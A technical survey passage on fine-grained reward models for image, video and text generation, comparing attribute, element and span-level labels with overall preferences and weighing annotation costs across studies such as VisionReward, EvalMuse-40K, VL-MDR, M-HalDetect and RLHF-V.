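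Rewarding only the verdict has a weakness, because a model choosing between two answers will be right half the time by luck. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tackled this problem for text-only reward models with a small supply of human critiques. Of their 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 came with one. A helper model learned from these to write a checklist of the points that a sound critique of a given pair should cover, and then wrote checklists for the other pairs as well. A second helper compared the reward model's critique with the checklist and marked each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the three counts, the critique's quality is

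$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers three points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. The reward model receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict is right, so a plausible critique that ends in the wrong choice earns no reward. The method beat the alternatives that Li and colleagues tested on seven text benchmarks. It also uses each human-written reason more widely than *MM-RLHF*, which applied each one only to the answer it was written for.

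### Yes-or-no questions and a weighted sum

Attribute scores, unlike written reasons, require someone to decide how much each quality counts. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses human preferences to set these weights. Its reward model scores generated images and videos by adding up the weighted answers to a long list of yes-or-no questions.

The questions form a hierarchy. Images have five broad dimensions, such as composition and fidelity, which divide into 18 narrower ones and then into 61 questions. Videos have nine dimensions, including stability and physics, with 20 subdivisions and 64 questions. RichHF-18K, the dataset by Liang and colleagues, has four scores per image.

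For each of the narrower dimensions, annotators picked a level on a scale instead of answering all 61 questions one at a time, and the researchers converted the level into answers. The scale for hands has five levels: perfect, essentially correct, minor errors, obvious errors and serious errors. Choosing "minor errors" answers four questions, because it means the hands are neither perfect nor essentially correct but have no obvious or serious errors. The 48,000 images yielded 3 million answers from fewer than 900,000 choices, and the 33,000 videos yielded 2 million answers.

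The conversion also affects how to interpret the annotators' consistency, which was about 89 percent for both images and videos. If one person chooses "minor errors" for a hand and another chooses "obvious errors", they still give the same answer to three of the four questions. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 65.3 percent agreement between ImageReward's annotators, who chose between whole images.

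Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer the questions. They first balanced the yes and no answers to each one, which left about 98,000 image questions for training out of the 3 million. The reward is the sum of the weights of all the questions answered "yes":

$$R = \sum_{i} w_i x_i, \qquad x_i = 1 \text{ for yes},\; 0 \text{ for no}$$

The researchers fit the weights to ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, they subtract one image's answers from the other's and choose weights so that σ(R_A − R_B) predicts which image people preferred. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a reward simple enough to interpret. They phrase every question so that "yes" is good, and the fitting procedure sets negative weights to zero. The model has few weights to learn, so it needs little data. Accuracy on the test set of the second Human Preference Score dataset was 77.6 percent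 with 200 pairs and 81.3 percent with 4,000, after which it stopped rising.

Here are four of the published weights, applied to two pictures for the prompt "a violinist playing on a rooftop at sunset":

| Question | Weight | Six fingers, with the sunset | Normal hands, no sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image show the prompt? | 2.354 | yes | no |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.211 | yes | yes |
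| Is the human body completely correct? | 0.082 | no | yes |
| Are the human hands perfect? | 0.072 | no | yes |
| **Sum** | | **2.565** | **0.365** |

The gap of 2.2 gives the picture of the six-fingered violinist a 90 percent chance of winning, but it should lose under the written rules for ImageReward's annotators. The weight on the prompt question is larger than the sum of all the other image weights, which is about 2.24. A developer can see this priority, which would be hidden in a preference pair, and can raise the weights on anatomy if they care more about it.

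People may care about a quality even if it has a low weight. On a separate test set, the model was right 90 percent of the time about whether hands were perfect, but only 26 percent of the time about whether they were essentially correct and 38 percent about whether they avoided obvious errors. The last two questions got a weight of zero, since unreliable answers can't help predict preferences. When two questions are similar, one may also get most of the weight, leaving little for the other.

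All this detail did little to improve predictions of people's preferences between images. VisionReward agreed with people on 59.5 percent of image pairs in the team's own benchmark, ignoring ties, compared with 57.6 percent for PickScore, which learned from plain choices. On the Human Preference Score test set, it reached 81.7 percent, slightly below the 83.3 percent of that dataset's own reward model. Its advantage was much larger on six-second videos, where it scored 72.1 percent and the best competitor scored 62.5 percent. That competitor was built for still images, so some of the gap probably comes from training on video.

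Accuracy rose as Xu and colleagues added questions, but their experiment didn't hold the annotation budget fixed. Collins and colleagues found that attribute scores can perform worse than a single overall rating when both cost the same.

### Pairs without a trade-off

In a weighted sum, a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another. Xu and colleagues trained the image generator SDXL with DPO on choices from Pick-a-Pic and used their questions to examine the results. Qualities had shifted unevenly in both the preferred images and the trained generator's output.

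Their remedy changes which pairs DPO sees. Let R_k be the part of the weighted sum that comes from dimension k. The researchers keep a pair only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every dimension:

$$R_k(y_w) \ge R_k(y_l) \quad \text{for every } k$$

The two violinist images would not qualify as a pair, because one follows the prompt better and the other has better fidelity. An image with both the sunset and normal hands could be paired with either of them. In the image experiment, the rule kept about 760,000 of a possible 1.76 million pairs.

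To test the rule, the team trained a video generator, CogVideoX-5B, on about 5,000 pairs selected with or without it. VisionReward itself scored the results:

| Training | Prompt match | Motion | Keeping shapes intact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.733 | 0.053 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by total score | 1.697 | 0.034 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
| DPO, winner at least as good on every dimension | 1.766 | 0.042 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

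Ordinary DPO made the objects in the videos hold their shape better, but the videos became more static and matched their prompts less well. With the rule, the match to the prompt improved, and motion still declined, but by less. The remaining decline may be because all four questions about how much the objects move have a weight of zero in the published weights. The motion score therefore depends entirely on the camera, and the rule can't protect object motion.

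Xu and colleagues also applied the rule for choosing pairs at three levels of detail, and the coarsest worked best. Requiring the winner to be at least as good on each of the broad dimensions gave the total of 4.573. Requiring this on each of the narrower dimensions gave 4.539, and requiring it on every single question gave 4.514, no better than ordinary DPO. Stricter rules leave fewer pairs, so the researchers had to lower their threshold on the total score to keep 5,000. The finest rule therefore probably selected pairs with smaller differences in quality.

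### One label for each part of the prompt

VisionReward gives the most weight to whether an image matches its prompt, which is itself a coarse question. In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) divided this into narrower questions. They collected 4,000 prompts, half from real users, and used 20 image generators to produce 40,000 images. GPT-4 split each prompt into elements and wrote a yes-or-no question about each element. For the violinist prompt, the elements might be the violinist, the playing, the rooftop and the sunset.

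Annotators rated how well the whole image matched the prompt on a five-point scale, then marked each element of the prompt as present or absent. The elements were fixed in advance, so annotators didn't have to decide where a fault in the prompt began or ended, but they could flag a prompt that had been split badly. They recorded malformed faces, hands and limbs separately, because the prompt's elements don't cover faults such as a sixth finger. Three people labelled each image, and the team collected more labels when those three people's overall ratings differed by two points or more.

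The team's scoring model, FGA-BLIP2, learns the overall rating and the element labels together:

$$\mathcal{L} = e^{v}\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{overall}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{elements}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}\big)$$

The first two terms measure how far the model's scores are from human scores, and the third trains the model to recognize which words of the prompt belong to an element. The factor e^v, where v is the variance of the ratings for a prompt's images, gives more weight to prompts with widely varying ratings. Without this factor, the model could do well by learning which prompts are difficult. Because the model learns ratings rather than choices, each score is meaningful on its own, unlike a Bradley–Terry reward.

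Han and colleagues then checked how well different scores tracked the human overall ratings, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order:

| Score for the whole image | Correlation with human overall ratings |
|---|---|
| FGA-BLIP2's overall score | 0.774 |
| Average of FGA-BLIP2's element scores | 0.681 |
| Average of the human element labels | 0.727 |

The model's direct score predicted the annotators' overall ratings better than even the average of their own element labels did. An average gives a missing violinist and a missing sunset equal weight, and a yes-or-no label can't show that a sunset is present but faint. Adding the averaged element scores to the overall score made almost no difference on this dataset, helped slightly on one outside benchmark, and hurt on another.

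This comparison concerns how to combine element scores once a model has them. It doesn't show whether learning the element labels improved the overall score, because the team didn't train a version without them. The labels did make the model better at finding what was missing. It judged 76.8 percent of elements correctly, compared with 68.2 percent for the best untrained method.

### Choosing the qualities for each question

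VisionReward scores every image with the same questions and weights. This approach works less well for a vision-language model, which may have to count cars in one answer and refuse a harmful request in the next. For image generation, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) instead writes explicit criteria for each prompt. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep a fixed list of 21 qualities for judging text about images, but train their reward model, VL-MDR, to pick the ones that matter for each query.

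The 21 qualities belong to seven groups and include object counting, object location, geometry and privacy. The training data began as 414,000 existing preference pairs, including those from *MM-RLHF*. Three vision-language models named the three most relevant qualities for each query and compared the two responses on those qualities. Chen and colleagues kept the 321,000 pairs for which all three models' overall winner matched the original label.

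VL-MDR first reads the image and the question, before the response, and estimates how relevant each quality is. It keeps the top three and ignores the rest. After reading the response, it scores the response on each quality and combines the three scores using weights that also depend on the question:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_{k \in \text{top 3}} \alpha_k\, \sigma(s_k)$$

Here s_k is the score for quality k, σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights α_k add up to 1. For a request to describe the woman at the bus stop, the model might select scene, object location and object attributes, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If the red-umbrella description's scores on these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 after applying σ, its reward is 0.27 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.53. Changing "red" to "blue" might raise the attribute score to 0.9 and the reward to 0.88. A developer could see from the separate scores that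 the attribute caused the difference, but not which word was wrong.

Training has three losses, which cover the choice of qualities, the comparison on each relevant quality and the overall comparison. The team trained several versions on the same 200,000 pairs to find out which parts mattered, and tested them on VL-RewardBench:

| Number of scores | Learns preferences for each quality | Selects qualities per query | Accuracy (%) |
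|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 64.6 |
| 21 | no | yes | 68.7 |
| 7 | yes | yes | 67.1 |
| 21 | yes | no | 69.8 |
| 21 | yes | yes | 70.8 |

The full model beat the single score by about six points. The version in the second row, with 21 scores, gained about four of those points. It learned only from overall preferences, apart from the selection of qualities, and it also beat the version with seven labelled scores. Training the 21 scores on labels for which response was better on each quality as well added about two more points, or roughly 26 of the benchmark's 1,250 pairs.

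The gain may be small partly because the detailed labels mostly repeat the overall one. Before filtering, about 85 percent of the judgments on single qualities matched the overall preference, and in 64 percent of pairs all three did. Selecting three qualities worked better than selecting fewer or more, which is unsurprising because the model's training labels always included three.

Producing separate scores takes almost no extra computation. VL-MDR used 0.22 GPU-hours on the benchmark, compared with 0.52 for UnifiedReward-Think, a generative model that writes out its reasoning and has the same average accuracy across categories.

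The extra detail made little difference when training a policy. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision-7B write six responses to each question, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair for DPO. Pairs chosen by VL-MDR raised the policy's score on LLaVA-Bench from 90.3 to 101.9, the same as pairs chosen by Skywork-VL Reward, which outputs a single number. On the other three benchmarks, the two policies' scores differed by at most 0.3 points. DPO received only the two responses and which one scored higher, so the policy never learned from the scores for separate qualities.

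## One overall rating against several scores at equal cost

Attribute labels often improve a reward model slightly, but the same money could pay for overall labels on more images. In 2024, Collins and colleagues compared these two options. In their experiment with real human ratings, a model trained on one overall label per image outperformed models trained on up to twelve attribute labels per image, even when the number of images was the same.

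### Two routes to a score

Both kinds of model start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from the image and its prompt. The coarse model passes the embedding through a small neural network that predicts whether people thought the image was good. The fine-grained model works in two stages. A network of the same size first predicts each attribute, such as whether the image is distorted, and a linear formula then combines the predictions:

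$$a_k = \sigma\big(f_k(e)\big), \qquad s = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k a_k\Big)$$

Here e is the embedding, a_k is the predicted probability that the image has attribute k, and s is the predicted probability that people consider the image good. Researchers call this a concept bottleneck model because information about the image reaches the final score only through the attributes.

Collins and colleagues trained the attribute network first and then fitted the weights to overall ratings, much as Xu and colleagues fitted VisionReward's weights to preference pairs. The fine-grained model therefore needs overall labels as well as attribute labels.

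### Real ratings

The first experiment used an existing set of about 5,000 images from DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they would be with it as a phone background, a T-shirt design or part of a slide deck. The researchers averaged each image's ratings and used a threshold to divide the images into good and bad.

The attribute labels came from models. PaLI, a vision-language model from Google, answered yes-or-no questions about eight qualities: distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing and funny. A second system, VQ², turned each prompt into questions and checked the image against them to produce four more labels, for whether the image matched the prompt's objects, attributes, actions and relations.

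The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a random good image above a random bad one. The coarse model did better than every fine-grained model. Among the fine-grained models, combining both groups of attributes worked better than using the eight image qualities alone. The coarse model's lead was even larger on a fixed budget, assuming every label costs the same.

The team then tested whether people could see the difference. They generated new images, scored them with both models, and selected 194 pairs in which one model scored one image much higher and the other model scored the other image higher. Three people judged each pair. Of the 582 votes, 149 (25.6 percent) went to the image the coarse model scored higher, 145 (24.9 percent) went to the one the fine-grained model scored higher, and 288 (49.5 percent) were unsure. The coarse model's advantage in predicting ratings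 didn't appear here, although with so many unsure votes the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

### A target made from known attributes

The first result may have arisen because the twelve attributes weren't the ones people cared about, so Collins and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew which attributes mattered. They replaced the human ratings with good or bad labels from a decision tree, which checked in turn whether PaLI had classified the image as photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic.

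A fine-grained model trained on those three attributes beat the coarse model, which was trained only on the tree's final decision. Adding the other five image qualities helped very little, and a model trained on those five alone performed much worse. It put weight on the nearest substitutes, such as "captivating" for "visually compelling", but they weren't close enough in meaning to replace the missing attributes.

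This experiment shows that attribute labels can help a reward model when they cover what determines the final judgment. The conditions were ideal for the labels because the target was an exact function of them, with no human disagreement or missing criteria. The best model still fell short of a perfect score, possibly because the embeddings left out some of the information it needed.

### What 100 hours of annotation buys

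Judging eight attributes separately took about three and a half times as long as making one overall choice, so the equal-cost assumption is wrong. Collins and colleagues timed the people who compared the pairs, with a separate task for each question. The overall choice took 52.7 seconds on average. Judging distortion took 56.1 seconds, and the other seven attributes took between 12.8 and 24.1 seconds each, for a total of 186.4 seconds across all eight.

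At those speeds, 100 hours of work would buy:

| Judgments on each pair | Seconds per pair | Pairs in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Overall choice | 52.7 | 6,831 |
| Eight attributes | 186.4 | 1,931 |
| Eight attributes and the overall choice | 239.1 | 1,505 |
| Photorealistic, visually compelling, chaotic and the overall choice | 112.4 | 3,202 |

The third row shows what a two-stage model costs if every pair gets every label. A developer could reduce that cost by collecting overall labels for only some pairs, because the linear formula has few weights to fit. If annotators made overall choices for only 500 pairs, they would have enough time left to label the attributes of about 1,790.

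Asking all the questions on one screen should save much more time, since annotators only have to study the images once. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts compared Chinese paintings on four attributes and overall quality, all on the same screen. They spent about 108 hours on 9,180 screens, or about 42 seconds for each set of five judgments. They had no prompts to read and saw the same paintings many times, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 239 seconds in the table. But in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), rating a caption took about 10 seconds and reading it accounted for a significant part of that, which also suggests that several questions can share much of the annotation time.

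The question format also affects annotation time and consistency. The same experts took about 7 hours to rate the 150 paintings one at a time on a five-point scale. Their comparisons took about 15 times as long but produced more consistent rankings, with an agreement score of 0.795 against 0.697 for the ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. On a small budget, ratings from several people may be better than comparisons from one. Rankings from three experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.910 with the full panel's rating-based ranking. One expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the panel's comparison-based ranking and took about five times as many hours as the three experts' ratings.

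Discarded labels also add to the cost. For HPSv3++, the 2026 successor to *HPSv3*, annotators compared images separately on prompt match and aesthetic quality. They produced about 309,000 labels, and the researchers kept about 212,000 after dropping those that two automatic judges both disagreed with. Each label they kept cost nearly one and a half times as much as each label collected.

### How far the negative result reaches

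Several features of the first experiment may have put the attribute labels at a disadvantage. PaLI's labels for "captivating" may differ from a person's, in which case the fine-grained model was trained on inaccurate labels. The overall labels were averages of nine human ratings, so they contained much less noise than a single rating, but the cost comparison counted each average as one label.

The linear formula also gives photorealism the same weight in every picture, although people may want a photorealistic picture for a slide and a cartoonish one for a T-shirt. The coarse model's neural network can learn more complicated patterns.

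Frozen embeddings affected both models, but they may have hurt the fine-grained one more. A label for distorted hands could train an image encoder to represent fingers. If the encoder is frozen and its embedding contains no information about fingers, the label is of little use.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoided all three restrictions on the fine-grained model in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*. Annotators judged 918,315 image pairs on aesthetics, detail, prompt match and overall quality. The researchers trained their whole reward model, MPS, including its encoders. The model takes the name of a quality as an extra input, so it can predict the overall preference without adding up attribute scores.

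| Accuracy of MPS (%) | Separate model for each quality | One model for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| Aesthetics | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Prompt match | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| Detail | 76.8 | 85.2 |

Here the attribute labels considerably improved the model's predictions of the attributes, but they improved its predictions of overall preference by only 0.7 points, and the joint model had four labels per pair instead of one. The researchers didn't test what the same effort would have achieved with overall labels on more pairs. A better way of combining image and text features raised accuracy on overall preference from 70.7 to 74.1 percent with no extra annotation.

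Together, the two studies suggest that the outright loss in the first experiment came partly from its setup. Neither study gives much reason to expect attribute labels to be the cheapest way to predict an overall preference.

### The average of four scores

A result from the same year seems to support finer labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) had GPT-4V score images from 1 to 5 on prompt match, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness. The resulting dataset, VisionPrefer, has 1.2 million preference choices. The team averaged the four scores, ranked the images for each prompt by that average, and trained a reward model, VP-Score, on the rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss.

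VP-Score predicted human choices better than reward models trained on any one of the four scores. Its average accuracy over three test sets was 70.5 percent, close to that of two models trained on human labels, the second Human Preference Score model (71.3) and PickScore (70.4).

But this compares four scores with one narrow score, such as harmlessness, rather than with one overall rating. A model that has only harmlessness scores to work from will obviously struggle to predict which image people like. Ties probably also widened the gap. GPT-4V gave most images the top score for fidelity and harmlessness, so either score alone can rank few pairs, whereas the average of four five-point scores can take 17 values.

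The four scores also took four times as many requests as one would have, because GPT-4V scored four images per request on a single quality. With the same number of requests, the team could have collected one overall score per image for four times as many prompts. They didn't train a model on such scores, so their result doesn't contradict the one from Collins and colleagues.

VisionPrefer shows a different benefit of separate scores. The team removed one score at a time, retrained the reward model, and used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. Removing prompt match, aesthetics or fidelity lowered the generator's win rate on that quality by only one to two points in human comparisons. Removing harmlessness had a much larger effect, raising the share of images that a detector flagged on unsafe prompts from 4.4 percent with all four scores to 20.2 percent. The share was similar for generators trained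 with PickScore (22.3 percent) or the second Human Preference Score model (21.1 percent).

People comparing ordinary pictures seldom have a reason to choose based on safety, so their overall choices contain little information about it. A developer who cares about a quality like safety may need to label it separately, even if the extra labels barely change how well the reward model predicts preferences.

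### Which attributes are worth paying for

The timing and voting data from Collins and colleagues can help show which questions are good value. An "unsure" answer takes time but doesn't order the pair. Dividing the time per answer by the share of answers that named one of the images gives the cost of a usable judgment:

| Question | Unsure (%) | Seconds per decided answer |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic | 37.5 | 31 |
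| Bright | 43.6 | 33 |
| Visually compelling | 63.6 | 45 |
| Captivating | 62.5 | 54 |
| Distorted | 31.3 | 82 |
| Chaotic | 73.9 | 92 |
| Overall preference | 49.5 | 104 |
| Disturbing | 83.2 | 114 |
| Funny | 98.6 | 914 |

By this measure, six of the attributes took less time than an overall judgment. "Funny" was the quickest question to answer, but each usable answer took about 15 minutes to collect, by far the longest of any question. These figures depend on the images and would presumably differ for a set of cartoons. An answer that takes little time to collect is also useless if nobody cares about the quality it measures, such as brightness in a picture where the lighting doesn't matter.

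One way to find qualities that matter is to ask people who judge images for a living. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, took their criteria for posters, logos and other graphic designs from interviews with professional designers. Ten designers then compared images from four generators, with one group judging style and the other judging how well the image followed a literal description. The researchers measured agreement by the average rank correlation between two designers, where 0 means no more agreement than chance:

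| Group | Overall preference | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.159 | Mood 0.147, visual hierarchy 0.128, typography 0.119, colour harmony 0.103 |
| Description | 0.163 | Correct text 0.224, layout 0.182, colour accuracy 0.144 |

Narrower questions didn't reliably make the designers agree more. Compared with the overall choice, they agreed more on correct text and layout, which they could check against the description, but less on all four style criteria. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, so some of the smaller differences may come from the prompts. The work took about 145 hours at roughly $90 an hour, or around 60 cents per comparison. At that price, it makes sense to start with the criteria people can check.

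Developers can also let annotators choose the criteria. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), annotators wrote their own for each input, which avoids a fixed list but creates more work. The researchers discarded 23 percent of the examples for invalid criteria, then another 15 percent for conflicting preferences among annotators. A cheaper option is to infer criteria from choices people have already made. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) automatically infers written principles from existing image preferences and sorts them into six groups, including composition, structural fidelity and prompt match. The method can suggest what to ask annotators about, but it can't find qualities that the original choices didn't reflect, such as safety.

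Once a developer has a list of attributes, they don't have to label every attribute of every image. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) describes a way to allocate a fixed number of labels across photographs of faces with 39 attributes each. Labelling 60 photographs in full takes 2,340 labels. The method instead draws 95 photographs, estimates how uncertain the model is about each of their 3,705 possible labels, and collects only the 2,340 most uncertain ones.

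Better attribute predictions may not improve the final score. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested selective labelling on a two-stage reward model for text, using ten attributes, including helpfulness and truthfulness, with GPT-4o in place of human annotators. The model learned the attributes faster from labels chosen to reduce its uncertainty most than from labels chosen at random, but its accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same.

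More recent systems often add narrower judgments to the overall one. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) combines an image's average win rate on separate qualities with its overall win rate. Training worked best with a weight of 0.7 on the separate qualities and 0.3 on the overall result, and using either one alone gave worse images and videos. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a reward model for general appeal on about 5 million overall votes on images from more than 100 generators, and uses separate scores to check whether the requested content is present and whether the generator added anything unwanted.

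## Marking and correcting spans of text

A low faithfulness score shows that a description contains an error but not where. When annotators mark or rewrite the false words, training can target those words directly. Researchers first developed rewards for specific spans of text in text-only models.

### A reward after each sentence

Wu and colleagues worked with a model that answers questions from a set of passages. Annotators marked three kinds of error in its answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on each kind. One judges whether each clause is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Another checks each sentence for false or unverifiable claims, and the last judges whether the whole answer is complete. Each reward goes to the last token of the segment it covers:

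$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\; w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here T_j^k is the position of the last token in segment j for reward model k, and w_k is that model's weight. The relevance and factuality models give +1 when they predict no error and −1 when they predict an error. The last term is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model.

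With the paper's weight of 0.5 on facts, the four sentences about the woman at the bus stop would earn +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. A token's training signal includes only rewards at or after its own position, so the penalty for the red umbrella affects its own sentence and the two before it, but not the later sentence about the cyclist. The algorithm can discount the penalty more for earlier tokens.

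The clearest test of this idea used a single kind of error, toxic language. An existing classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1. In one version, the policy, GPT-2, received a single reward at the end, equal to one minus the score of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the score. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differ only in when the policy receives the reward. Training with the single reward lowered the average toxicity of the worst of four samples from 0.192 to 0.130, and training with sentence rewards lowered it to 0.081. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so even a few intermediate rewards made a difference.

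The question-answering experiment is harder to interpret because the new method changed both where rewards were given and how many reward models were used. Human raters found the fine-grained policy's answers more complete than those of a policy trained on whole-answer preferences in 19.5 percent of cases and less complete in 9.5 percent. On overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained policy in 30.5 percent of cases and the other policy in 24.5 percent, with the rest tied. With 200 test questions, that is 61 wins against 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

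The three rewards also conflicted with one another. Without the relevance reward, answers grew about 76 percent longer because the policy copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, answers became more relevant but much less accurate. With span labels, annotators don't have to weigh such errors against each other, but the developer still does when setting the reward weights.

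### Marking image descriptions

Later in 2023, Gunjal and colleagues applied span labels to text about images. They had InstructBLIP write four descriptions of each of 4,000 photographs, and ten annotators marked segments of the 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. An implausible interpretation counted as inaccurate. Unmarked text counted as accurate, which saved annotators the effort of marking connecting words but also meant that any error they overlooked was labelled accurate.

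The resulting dataset, M-HalDetect, has no preferred and rejected outputs, so the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't apply. The researchers instead turned InstructBLIP into a classifier that predicts a label at the last token of each segment. The model processes text from left to right, so its prediction at that token can use the whole segment. The loss excludes predictions at all other tokens.

An annotator might divide the third sentence about the woman into "She holds a", "red" and "umbrella". In the segment version of the data, each piece has its own label, and only "red" is marked inaccurate. The sentence version has one label, at the end of the sentence. If any segment is inaccurate or unsure, the whole sentence is labeled inaccurate, including correct words like "She holds a". Gunjal and colleagues found that few sentences in their data were only partly inaccurate, which limits this mislabeling.

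They trained classifiers with two classes, where analysis counts as accurate, and with three, where it has its own class:

| Unit | Accuracy with two classes (%) | Accuracy with three classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 79.2 | 71.4 |
| Segments | 83.9 | 77.2 |

The segment classifiers look better, but the rows aren't directly comparable because they count different units. A long sentence with one wrong word is probably harder to judge than the word alone. The segment classifiers also received the annotators' boundaries, which may reveal part of the answer, since an annotator has little reason to separate "red" from the rest of a sentence unless that word is wrong. A new description comes without boundaries, so the researchers could use only the sentence classifiers to select outputs.

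### Choosing the most truthful description

To score a description, Gunjal and colleagues average a penalty over its L sentences:

$$s(y) = -\frac{1}{L} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(\text{sentence } j \text{ has no hallucination})$$

A lower score is better. Suppose the classifier gives the four sentences about the woman probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.85. The score is 0.38, and most of it comes from the third sentence, about the umbrella. Changing "red" to "blue" in that sentence might raise its probability to 0.90 and lower the score to 0.11.

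But the average can also improve without any correction. If the description ended with "The scene has an air of quiet patience" and the classifier gave that sentence a probability of 0.99, the score would fall from 0.38 to 0.31, with the umbrella still described as red. The two-class model had this weakness in practice. It gave very high probabilities to analysis, probably because recognizing an interpretation as harmless is easier than verifying a factual claim. Best-of-n sampling with that model would therefore favour descriptions with more interpretation and fewer facts. The researchers instead used the three-class model, which reduced the problem and was about as good at detecting inaccurate sentences.

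They then had annotators mark new descriptions of 50 other images. The measure was the share of words that were truthful, leaving out analysis so that a model couldn't improve its result by interpreting more:

| Method for InstructBLIP | Truthful (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Cut in hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training or selection | 71 | 29 | – |
| Best of 16 | 82 | 18 | 38 |
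| Best of 64 | 87 | 13 | 55 |
| Segment-level DPO | 83 | 17 | 41 |

The worst of 64 descriptions were only 53 percent truthful, so the reward model was separating good samples from bad ones. It also worked on descriptions from other models. Choosing the best of 16 descriptions raised the truthful share from 80.5 to 83.4 percent for LLaVA and from 47.6 to 70.7 percent for mPLUG-Owl. The paper reports a 57 percent reduction in hallucination for mPLUG-Owl, but the reduction calculated from these figures is 44 percent.

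### DPO without pairs

Best-of-64 sampling requires 64 descriptions for every one that the user sees. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this cost by training the policy on the marked segments directly. Their loss for one segment y, given the image, the instruction and all the text before it, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta k), \qquad k = \begin{cases} \rho(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is accurate} \\ -\rho(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

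Here ρ is the same log ratio as in ordinary DPO. If the reference model gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and training lowers this to 0.2, the loss for that segment falls from 0.69 to 0.46 with the paper's β of 0.5. For an accurate segment, the loss instead falls as the segment becomes more likely.

This loss is modelled on DPO but can't be derived the same way, because with only one segment there is no second reward to cancel the term Z(x). It also indicates only that "red" is wrong, so the probability taken from "red" can go to "green" as easily as to "blue".

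How the loss treated analysis also mattered a great deal here. The policy's descriptions were 83 percent truthful when the loss ignored analysis, but 70 percent truthful, slightly worse than before training, when the loss treated it as undesirable. The researchers suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. Making that sentence less likely would also make the model less likely to stop, so it would continue past the details it can describe accurately.

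Gunjal and colleagues noticed that training for truthfulness also made descriptions slightly more generic and perhaps less precise. Their measure can't detect this, since a vague description can be entirely truthful.

### Correcting instead of ranking

For *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to find false segments and rewrite them. They argued that responses with different flaws are hard to rank, and that even a clear preference doesn't reveal the right answer. If an umbrella is neither red nor green, but one description calls it red and the other calls it green, the preferred description still teaches the model a wrong colour.

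They make a similar point about M-HalDetect, which marks what is false without supplying what is true. A correction does both, and it automatically produces a preference pair in which the corrected copy is preferred to the original. Such a pair contains little shallow bias or random variation.

The annotators corrected about 1,400 responses from Muffin, a vision-language model that some of the same researchers had built. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 rewritten segments. Objects accounted for 41.2 percent of the corrections, positions for 20.3 percent, numbers for 16.5 percent and attributes, such as the colour of an umbrella, for 10.0 percent.

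Corrections can still introduce bias, because the natural fix for an invented object is often to delete it. The preferred responses may therefore tend to mention fewer things, and the policy could learn to say less. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response as the RLHF-V model, although Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4V's higher image resolution and stronger language model.

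### Giving the corrected words more weight

Yu and colleagues replace DPO's plain sum of token log probabilities with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{corrected}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, which keeps longer responses from scoring higher just because of their length. The researchers set γ to 5 and keep the rest of the DPO loss the same. They call the method dense direct preference optimization.

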